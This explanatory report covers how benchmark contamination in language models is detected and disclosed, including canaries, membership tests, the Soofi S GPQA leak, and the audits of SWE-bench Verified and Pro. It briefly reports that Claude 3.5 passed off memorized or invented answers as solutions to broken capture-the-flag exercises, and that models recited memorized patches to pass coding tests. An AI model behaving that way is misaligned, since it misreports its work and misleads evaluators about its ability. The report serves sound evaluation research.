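*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports that major providers increasingly restrict or disable access to log-probabilities. Without log-probabilities, auditors have to work with the text alone.

One approach, which OpenAI has automated, is to give the model the first part of a test item and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, that can be very strong evidence that it was trained on the item. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, list conditions that rule out chance and copying from the prompt: the reproduced passage should be long (about 50 tokens) and hard to guess, and the prompt should be short or random-looking.

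Auditors can also count shorter matches between a model's output and the benchmark text. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) checked whether models could predict the exact next words at five places in each maths problem. Aquila2-34B got four or more places right in 55% of 3,000 problems from the MATH training set, but in only 12% of 3,000 problems from the test set. For phi-1.5, a much smaller model, the figure was 0.3% on both. The Aquila2 result shows how far training on a set of problems can raise the match rate, but it is not evidence of misconduct, because developers are allowed to train on a training set.

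A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one. A model may recall an answer without being able to recite the question, and a chat model may comment on the text instead of continuing it.

*CleanScore* perturbs the items by rewording them, and GSM1k's makers compared old items with matched new ones. Both methods also require only text, and neither depends on the model reciting anything.

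The newest text-only detector, which Lau and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether extra context improves a model's predictions. The auditor chooses up to 16 places in a document and asks the model for the next token at each, once with only the preceding text and once with excerpts from three similar documents added before it. The excerpts usually improve predictions on an unfamiliar text because they show its typical vocabulary and format. If the model has memorized the text, they add little and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. For example, on a patent text from the training data of Pythia-410M, a small model, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. On a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

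The method separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUROC of 95% across 11 open models whose training data is known. Three earlier text-only methods scored between 56% and 73%. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

The method did not work on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 93% of cases without the excerpts, these models replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document. The method also relies on letting the user write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature that some providers have withdrawn for newer models. In addition, strong models already predict ordinary text so well that the excerpts change few of their predictions.

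### Marks planted in advance

Benchmark creators can make contamination easier to detect by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters. The creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, asked that every page containing or discussing the tasks include one. Developers can then remove these pages from their training data, and a model that reproduces the string has probably trained on at least one of them.

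According to the post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced BIG-bench's canary string. This does not prove that they trained on the tasks, because blog posts about AI evaluation also contain the string. The post also reports that Google chooses not to filter by canary string and removes benchmark questions by other methods. A model trained on data filtered this way could learn the string from a blog post even if the developer had removed every task. A model can also train on the tasks without seeing the string, since anyone can copy the questions and leave it out.

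Choosing the canary at random makes it a proper statistical test. Suppose the benchmark's maker generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one with the benchmark and keeps the other 999 secret. An auditor later ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model has not seen the published string, that string is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. The ordering test uses the same reasoning. Zhang, Das and colleagues add that the string should be meaningless and out of readers' sight, for example in a web page's hidden code, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

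Watermarking puts a detectable pattern into the wording of the questions. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the benchmark's maker phrases the questions to contain more green words than usual. A model trained on them becomes slightly more likely to produce green words, which anyone with the key can measure. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work that detected this effect when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A benchmark normally makes up a far smaller share of pre-training data, though it could reach 5% of a small fine-tuning set.

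All of these marks must be added before publication, so they cannot help with copies of older benchmarks already in circulation.

### When a detector measures date or style

To decide how high a score such as Min-K% must be to raise suspicion, an auditor needs examples of text that the model has not seen. Text written after the model's training data ends is the easiest choice, but it mentions new people, events and products, and a detector may respond to these differences instead of to the model's memory of the text.

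*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested how well such differences alone separate "seen" texts from "unseen" ones, using simple programs that don't consult any AI model. On WikiMIA, a program that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. A program that used the words in each article identified 94.7%. The best published membership test, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%. The simple programs beat the best reported results on all eight datasets tested, so good results on these datasets are not evidence that a detector can recognize training data.

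*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested Min-K%, a method for detecting whether a model trained on a given text, on two sets of Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on. One set came from the same period as the training data and the other from after 2023. Min-K% still distinguished them, so it must have been responding to some other difference between the two sets.

Researchers have continued to use WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a newer log-probability method on it and on a second dataset, MIMIR. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, the updated WikiMIA-24 probably has the same flaw because it only moves the dates.

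Style and subject matter can mislead a detector even when the dates match. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag unseen items that closely resemble training items. An algebra question written last week could look contaminated because the model trained on similar ones.

Zhang, Das and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate a related problem. Suppose a developer removes every passage of the novels from the training data but keeps reviews and encyclopedia articles about them. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version whose hero is called Leo Osborne, although the two names are about equally common in Britain. A test that compares the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novels.

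Some researchers argue that nobody can calculate the false-positive rate of an ordinary membership test on a commercial model. That would require training the same model again without the disputed text, which is far too expensive even for someone who knows the rest of the training data. A random canary avoids this problem because its maker creates a set of possible canaries in advance and picks one at random.

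### Ten detectors on reasoning models

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors on six benchmarks of maths and science questions. The researchers split each benchmark at random so that the two halves would not differ systematically in date or style. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one half, along with worked answers from a stronger model and other training material, and kept the other half unseen. Each detector scored eight of the model's responses to every question, and the researchers measured how well the scores separated the two halves.

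At this stage, the contamination had raised the model's average benchmark score by 8.8 percentage points, and some methods could detect it. LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, had an average AUROC of 89%. Three methods that need no reference model (loss, Min-K%, and Max-K%, which uses the most likely tokens instead of the least likely) averaged about 73%. A simpler reference method reached 66%. The other five, including the neighbour method and two that look for memorized text, scored between 50% and 56%, hardly better than guessing.

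The researchers then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, a normal step in building a reasoning model.

| Detector | AUROC after contaminated fine-tuning | AUROC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K% | 69.8% | 52.4% |

With more reinforcement learning, the last three methods fell to around 50%, because they depend on the difference in log-probability between seen and unseen questions, which had shrunk. But the model still had much of its unfair advantage. After the short period of reinforcement learning, it averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had received the same kinds of training without the leaked questions.

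The detectors also performed poorly on four finished reasoning models that the researchers had fine-tuned on benchmark questions. LiRA's average AUROC ranged from 52% to 66%. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, which suggests that they had learned something that carried over to similar questions. This leaves little difference between the halves for a detector to measure, even though the scores have risen.

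The exact percentages are uncertain because two of the six benchmarks are editions of the AIME competition with only 30 questions each, so their AUROC figures compare 15 questions with the other 15. LiRA's lead may also be hard to reproduce in a real audit, because the method assumes access to data similar to the model's training data.

### A field test of newer methods

A single question gives only a weak signal of contamination, so newer detectors combine the evidence from a whole dataset. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of these detectors on models whose training data is at least partly documented. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures.

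The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several membership scores to check whether the suspect items are more likely to be training data than a comparison set the model has not seen. It was correct in 28 of 32 cases when the two sets were closely matched samples from the Pile, a public collection of training text. It failed on OLMo 2, whose developers did not train it on the training sets of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. With each benchmark's test set as the comparison, the method wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the model had trained on both training sets. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that it detected a difference in difficulty or style between the benchmarks' training and test questions.

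Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a language model write the comparison set, so the auditor does not need to find one. On samples from the Pile the size of a typical benchmark, only 12 of its 32 verdicts were right, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. The language model had too little text to learn from, and its imitations were easy to tell from the real text. When a language model trained on much more text wrote the comparison sets, 23 verdicts were right.

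CoDeC uses the same idea as the November 2026 detector, but measures the effect of extra context through log-probabilities. It flagged both the training and test portions of every Pile sample, but an auditor needs to tell the two apart, because developers may train on a benchmark's training set but not on its test set. The text-only version may well have the same weakness. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend CoDeC for comparing many models on one dataset, where an unusually high score would justify a closer look.

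### False accusations and clean results

Suppose an auditor uses a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% to check one model on 40 benchmarks, none of which were in the model's training data. On average the detector will flag 40 × 0.05 = 2 of them. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. A journalist who reported only the flagged benchmarks would wrongly accuse the developer of contamination.

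The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common contamination is. If ten contaminated benchmarks are added to the clean ones and the detector catches 60% of them, it flags six contaminated benchmarks and two clean ones, so a quarter of its flags are wrong. If only two contaminated benchmarks were added, the detector would catch 1.2 on average, and most of its flags would be wrong.

The auditor can compensate by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 benchmarks, 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which limits the chance of any false accusation to 5%. The basic ordering test then needs at least 799 shuffles, since 1/800 = 0.00125. The stricter threshold also makes the detector miss more real contamination.

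A clean result is informative only if the detector would have found any contamination present. An auditor can check this by running the detector on text that the model has almost certainly seen. Lau and colleagues did so with Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, and the scores for such text were close to those for text from 2026. On all five commercial systems they audited, including the two Claude models, MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 text. The detector could not reliably recognize familiar text in any of these systems, so an auditor cannot conclude from the scores that the models had not seen MMLU.

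## What undisclosed training data prevents auditors from knowing

Most developers neither publish their training data nor let outsiders search it for benchmark items.

### What a search could settle

An auditor who suspects contamination has five questions, and each answer affects how far to discount the score.

| Question | Why it matters | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model see the item? | If not, the score needs no correction | A search of all the training data |
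| In what form? | Reworded copies can raise scores even on items nobody copied, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with MuSR | A search by meaning as well as by wording |
| How often? | Four copies raised accuracy by more than 15 points in an experiment by Bordt and colleagues | The number of copies and of passes over the data |
| At what stage? | Models can forget early copies, and later training can revive the effect | The order in which the developer used the data |
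| Did the developer's filter work? | Standard filters miss most reworded copies | The filtered data and the filter's settings |

To answer all five questions, an auditor needs a copy of the data and must also know how many times, and in what order, the developer used each part of it.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes disputes that information about training data could resolve. One concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The research organization Transluce found that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken exercises with memorized or invented answers. Memorized answers are easy to spot in broken exercises, which nobody could solve properly, but in working exercises they look like skill. In another dispute, critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3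 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI denied it, and outsiders cannot check who is right.

### The Stanford survey of 30 models

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University define train-test overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. They examined how 30 developers reported it for their flagship models, using results published before September 2024. For each model, they listed the public benchmarks on which the developer had reported scores, then searched its papers, technical reports and web pages for words such as "contamination" and "overlap".

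A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer had reported a meaningful overlap figure for its benchmarks and clearly explained how it arrived at that figure. Developers who removed matching items before training could count as reporting zero overlap. The team contacted every developer whose model had failed and invited a response. In the end, nine models passed and 21 failed (the paper's text gives 23 failures, but its table lists 21).

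| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed: public training data | Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE 7B, StarCoder 2 |
| Passed: published analysis or filtering | GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3, Apple Intelligence |
| Failed: too little detail about the method | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Failed: no analysis | 20 others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, DeepSeek and Phi 3 |

Three of the nine developers supplied the necessary information only after the team had contacted them.

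The survey's standard was lenient, since the team did not assess the quality of developers' methods. An overlap figure also covers only the test set that the developer measured. OpenAI reported no contamination in the recent Codeforces problems it used to test GPT-4, but that result did not cover the older problems, which GPT-4 had apparently memorized.

Even an accurate overlap figure can be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile, a public collection of training text, for passages from various test sets. Some matches were leaked questions, such as an MMLU statement about normal subgroups in algebra. Others were quotations from news articles, the full name of a Nikon lens, the alphabet in capital letters, or stock exam phrases such as "a complete and accurate list of the". An overlap of 10% could mean that a tenth of the questions had leaked, or that the questions and the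 training data quote the same newspapers. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues prefer the neutral word "overlap" to "contamination". They want developers to publish the figure alongside every score on a public test, just as statisticians publish confidence intervals.

### Disclosure after the survey

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Twelve of the companies had published capability results for their flagship models. None had adequately disclosed train-test overlap. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had passed the Stanford survey with earlier models, but none earned the index's point for overlap disclosure with o3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 or Palmyra X5. Several researchers worked on both the index and the survey, so the two results are not fully independent judgments of what counts as adequate.

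Five of the index's indicators cover training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether a third party has access to it, and whether others could replicate it. Companies met 15% of these on average, and eight companies met none. IBM met all five, and without it the average falls to about 8%. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models, but of the five indicators they met only the one for size. An auditor can therefore see the probabilities these models assign to text but cannot search their training data.

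In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may reflect stricter criteria, since Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and tightened others. The fall in participation is more direct evidence that companies have become less open. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

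The index covers only companies, so it leaves out non-profit developers such as Ai2, which publishes the training data for its OLMo models.

### GPQA questions in Soofi S

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can find benchmark questions in it, as a case from July 2026 shows. Soofi S is a German and English language model built by a consortium of German research institutes and companies with government funding. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's training data came to include rephrased questions from GPQA, including some from GPQA-Diamond.

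The questions were in QA-base, a dataset the developers had built by rephrasing training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Developers are allowed to use a benchmark's training questions, but GPQA has none. Its makers published all the questions as a single test set, and Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels such a set "train" by default. The developers' software selected data by label, so it rephrased the test questions and added them to the mixture in English and in machine-translated German.

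Shortly after the release, people who examined the published dataset noticed the GPQA questions without needing to test the model. According to Soofi's website, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, the consortium was still trying out the model with industrial partners and had not released it for general use.

The developers had seen no warning in their own monitoring. During the training phase that included QA-base, the model's GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% (from about 64 to 86 correct answers out of 198). Scores on other tests also rose in that phase, by 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and maths part of MMLU. The developers had mixed all the phase's data evenly, which spread out the rephrased questions and made a sudden jump unlikely.

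Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions. To find out, the developers would have to repeat the phase without them. The phase used about a quarter of the 27 trillion training tokens, so at the run's average rate, repeating it would take roughly 60,000 hours of processor time on expensive AI chips. The published records still help an auditor judge the risk. They show that the exposure came late in training, which left the model little time to forget, and that the copies were spread through the phase, which helped models retain test questions in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues.

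Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated their averages without GPQA for every model they had compared, and published a corrected dataset. They found that the same labelling problem had also let in test questions from TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had not reported scores on these benchmarks, but disclosed the problem so that nobody would misread other people's scores on them.

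In future, they will check every dataset against a list based on its original publication, which should prevent this error. They will also search their training data for n-grams from the tests they use, though that search might well have missed the rephrased GPQA questions.

### The cost of being open

Soofi's developers had to withdraw a score of 43.4% and faced a public correction over a fault that an outsider could not have found in the same way at Google, OpenAI or xAI. These companies have not published their training data, so nobody outside them can search it for GPQA questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists scores of 95.45% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 95.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.70% for xAI's Grok 4.6. These high scores are not evidence of contamination, since the models are far more capable than Soofi.

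Rerunning a benchmark does not correct for memorization, because a model that has memorized the answers will also get a high score when someone else runs the test. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own measurements, and found that most agreed closely. This is good evidence that developers rarely overstate their models' scores, but it does not show whether the models had memorized the answers.

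Spiesberger and colleagues similarly found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo's public data. Ranking developers by their known contamination cases would put the most open ones at the bottom. A fairer comparison would also record whether anyone could have found such a case at each company.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Wan and colleagues note that ongoing copyright litigation discourages developers from being open about training data, and that Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A developer that lists its sources makes it easier for rights holders to sue, while a rival that used the same sources in secret avoids that risk. This is a good reason not to publish the data or a full list of sources, but a much weaker reason to withhold overlap figures. A developer could report, for example, that 12 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions were in its data without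 saying which books or websites it had copied.

Developers also withhold training data because choosing and cleaning it is expensive, and a rival could copy the result for free. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. IBM still gives a third party access to its data and describes it in enough detail for others to replicate it. But business customers may value that openness more than a small lead in capability, so OpenAI or Google might lose something by doing the same. Rivals would learn little about the rest of the data if a developer published only its overlap with one benchmark.

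Licences prevent some developers from publishing all the data they use. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promises to release only the data for which it holds redistribution rights. Soofi's developers paid for Genios, a collection of 916 German newspaper and trade-press archives, and can publish only summary statistics about it. Genios supplied 1.3% of the data prepared for the first training phase, or about 300 billion tokens counting repeats. That is around 90 times the size of QA-base, so even a small unpublished share could contain many benchmarks undetected, although newspaper archives are unlikely to contain GPQA questions. Developers may still be able to search text they cannot redistribute and report what they find.

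Privacy is harder to deal with because training data can include personal details from the web and conversations with users, and publishing it would make them easier to find. But removing the conversations would also remove any test questions that researchers had sent to the model. A search service that returns only the number of matches would reveal much less about the people in the data.

Developers can also point to the size of the data, since even Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data by meaning. But developers already process every document to train on it, and a simple n-gram search adds comparatively little work. An auditor with limited resources can start with the smaller datasets from later training stages, such as QA-base, which has 3.3 billion tokens, about 0.01% of what Soofi S was trained on.

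### What the EU and California require

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025. Companies must use a European Commission template, which covers the main public datasets, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and the web domains they collected the most content from.

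California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the dates of collection. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information and whether they used synthetic data.

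Neither law requires developers to measure train-test overlap or to list the benchmarks in their data. If an EU summary names a website that hosts test sets, an auditor learns that test items may have leaked into the training data, but not whether they did. The collection dates disclosed under AB 2013 can be more useful, because data collected before a benchmark was published cannot contain copies of it, although it may contain the material its makers drew on.

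Soofi's developers could have complied with both laws without revealing the GPQA problem, because they believed QA-base contained only training questions and would have described it that way. The EU's AI Office can request more detailed documentation, including where the data came from and how the developer filtered it, but the public has no right to see these documents.

### Checking without publishing everything

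The simplest partial remedy is for developers to search their training data for benchmark items and publish the results. A useful report gives both the share of items that overlap with the training data and the score on the rest. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark, and 10% of the items overlap. If it scores 78% on the other items, it must have scored 98% on the overlapping ones, since 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 98 = 80. A cautious reader would use the 78%. But if the search missed reworded copies of some items, those items will be counted as clean and may still inflate that score.

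Overlap figures are also hard to compare, because developers search for passages of different lengths and count different things as a match. Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade developers to measure overlap with the same benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the team could not get the wider industry to join, which it attributes to a lack of incentives.

A developer can at least publish the names of the test sets it tries to remove from its training data. Hugging Face does this for the later training stages of its SmolLM3 model, and the list includes GPQA-Diamond. Someone still has to search the data to find out whether the removal succeeded.

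Developers could let a trusted third-party auditor search their training data for test items. The auditor would submit the items, and the developer's computers would return the number of matches with a few words around each one. The auditor could then judge whether a match was a leaked question or a common phrase, without receiving a copy of the data. The service would also have to search by meaning to find rephrased questions.

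If the test is secret, the auditor may not want to show its items to the developer. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets two parties count the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. The developer and the auditor could each turn their texts into a list of n-grams and compare the lists this way. In its basic form, the method finds only exact matches, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary n-gram search.

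Secure hardware is more flexible. The developer loads the training data into a protected part of a processor that neither side can read, and the auditor loads the test items and a search program into the same place. The processor runs the program and signs a statement that identifies the code it ran. In principle, the program could search by meaning as well as by wording.

Both methods show that the search was honest, but a developer could still leave a contaminated file out of the data it supplies. To guard against this, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of every file before training. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would also have to prove that it trained the model on those files and no others, which is the hardest part because the proof has to cover the entire training run.

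### Giving every model the same practice

Hardt proposes training all models on the same practice material before a test, which avoids the need to know what was in each model's earlier training data. This is meant to make comparisons between models fairer, even if nobody can fully explain the individual scores. Hardt studies why benchmarks have driven progress despite their faults, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine.

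Suppose model A scores 70% on school maths problems and model B scores 60%. After an evaluator trains both on the same practice problems, A scores 74% and B scores 75%. A's original lead probably came from earlier training on such problems, not from a greater ability to learn maths.

In 2024, Moritz Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner reported giving dozens of open models the same task-relevant training before testing them. Newer models had outscored older ones trained with similar compute on MMLU and GSM8K, but this advantage largely disappeared after the added training. In later work, Hardt's group found that such training also made model rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

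The method does not correct for leaked test items. If model A has memorized 20 of the test's answers, extra training on other problems will not give model B those answers, and A may keep its lead. The method also needs practice questions that are separate from the test, and GPQA has none. It cannot be used on many closed commercial systems. Its scores describe the models after extra training, while a buyer will use the released versions.

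It is better suited to what remains in QA-base. Even without the GPQA questions, the dataset gives Soofi S practice on rephrased training questions from other standard benchmarks, which rival models may not have had. Since the corrected dataset is public, evaluators could train other open models on it before comparing them with Soofi S.

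## The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro test whether a model can repair or extend real software. OpenAI recommended both, but withdrew its support for Verified in February 2026 and for Pro in July. Its audits found tasks whose tests reject correct repairs, and its researchers got models to recite some of the answers. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that would reject an equally good repair from a programmer who had never seen the original.

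OpenAI used these tasks to judge risk as well as to promote its models. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of the company's "medium" risk level for model autonomy.

### How a past repair becomes a test item

Each item starts from a repair that programmers have already made:

1. A user reports a problem with an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.
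2. Programmers write a repair and tests for it, and the project's maintainers accept both.
3. The benchmark's maker restores the project to its state before the repair. The model receives this old code and the text of the report.
4. The harness applies the model's changes and runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes on the old code and checks that the model has not broken anything else.

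The model's repair must pass every test. The programmers' own repair, called the gold patch or reference patch, shows that a solution exists, but a different repair can also pass.

The weak point is the tests, which programmers wrote to check one particular change, often after a long discussion of what it should do. The model gets only the report. In the original SWE-bench, from 2023, many tasks had tests that did not match their reports. To create Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, three to a problem, and kept 500.

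### Faulty tests in Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score, the company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the audited problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human.

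| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation that the description does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for extra functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The task pylint-4551 has the first fault. The task is to change a program that draws diagrams of other programs so that the diagrams show the type of each variable. The programmers who originally made this change put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import this function by name, but the name does not appear in the task's report. If a model writes the same function under another name, the test file stops with an error before it checks any diagrams.

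In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the task describes. The task is to fix `nthroot_mod`, which finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The reported bug is that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. But the original programmers fixed two other reported bugs at the same time, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

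The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer tests that reject correct repairs, since o3 passed them consistently, but some of their tests could be too lenient. If the engineers' judgments are right, 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark.

That is still higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of tasks were flawed. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that the projects' maintainers had accepted every repair. Their approval is good evidence that a repair works, but it doesn't show that someone unfamiliar with the project could tell from the report what the tests require. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and runs 484 of its 500 tasks.

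A list compiled by Morph, a company that sells AI coding services, includes a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At that score, the model failed only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI had noticed something similar in its model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue report does not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a toolkit for building websites, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

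The researchers then automated the search for such memorized material. They gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference patch and tests, and had it question another model over 15 turns, varying its approach. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed about the task. For the most serious cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and the researchers read the examples they published.

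The models tested were GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three recalled details of some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others.

Gemini's output is the most convincing evidence of contamination. Given only the identifier django-11099, it reproduced details of the problem description and the reference patch, including the line numbers. The patch stops usernames from ending in an invisible line break, which can't be inferred from the identifier.

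GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence saying that Django should not query its database when a username is missing. It produced the two lines that the reference patch adds, including a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, although OpenAI calls its output the exact reference patch. There, they would block logins on sites that store the username under another name, such as an email field.

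Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package. The reference patch deletes those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix. The quotation shows that Claude had memorized part of Astropy, but it could have done so without training on the solution.

OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software development, but its evidence does not establish this. OpenAI did not report in its post how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. It reported that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, but gave no figures for the effect.

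Verified scores also still partly agree with scores on Pro. Morph lists eight models whose developers reported results on both. The top four on Verified (Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5) rank in the same order on Pro, while the other four are within 0.4 points of one another on Verified. Verified may therefore still separate models that are far apart, but the two benchmarks are built so similarly that some of the agreement could come from shared faults.

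### How Pro was meant to avoid these faults

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale holds back the other 858. The reference patches change an average of 107 lines in four files.

Scale also builds its items from past repairs, but people rewrite the original discussion as a problem statement and a list of requirements. They can add the names of functions that the tests use, which should prevent faults like the one in pylint-4551. They also check that the tests are relevant and give stable results.

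To reduce contamination, Scale took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale expected AI developers to avoid such code for legal reasons. But the licences do not stop web crawlers from copying it. In a Hacker News discussion, one of Pro's makers called the approach a "best attempt at decontamination".

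OpenAI's test for memorization found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. But developers soon began to qualify their scores. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's Pro score with an asterisk and wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports that its memorization checks flagged some of the problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version.

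### The July audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that increase may not reflect better models. Scale lists two results for GPT-5 on the public set, 23.3% in its first runs and 41.8% in a later one. Scale gave some runs a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, and others no cap and 250 turns, which may explain much of the difference.

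OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. It flagged 286 of them, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code to see whether a missing requirement was reasonable to infer. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
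- Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

The reviewers found tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that let incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project. The prompt specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

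OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the company endorsed Pro. OpenAI did not name a replacement but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

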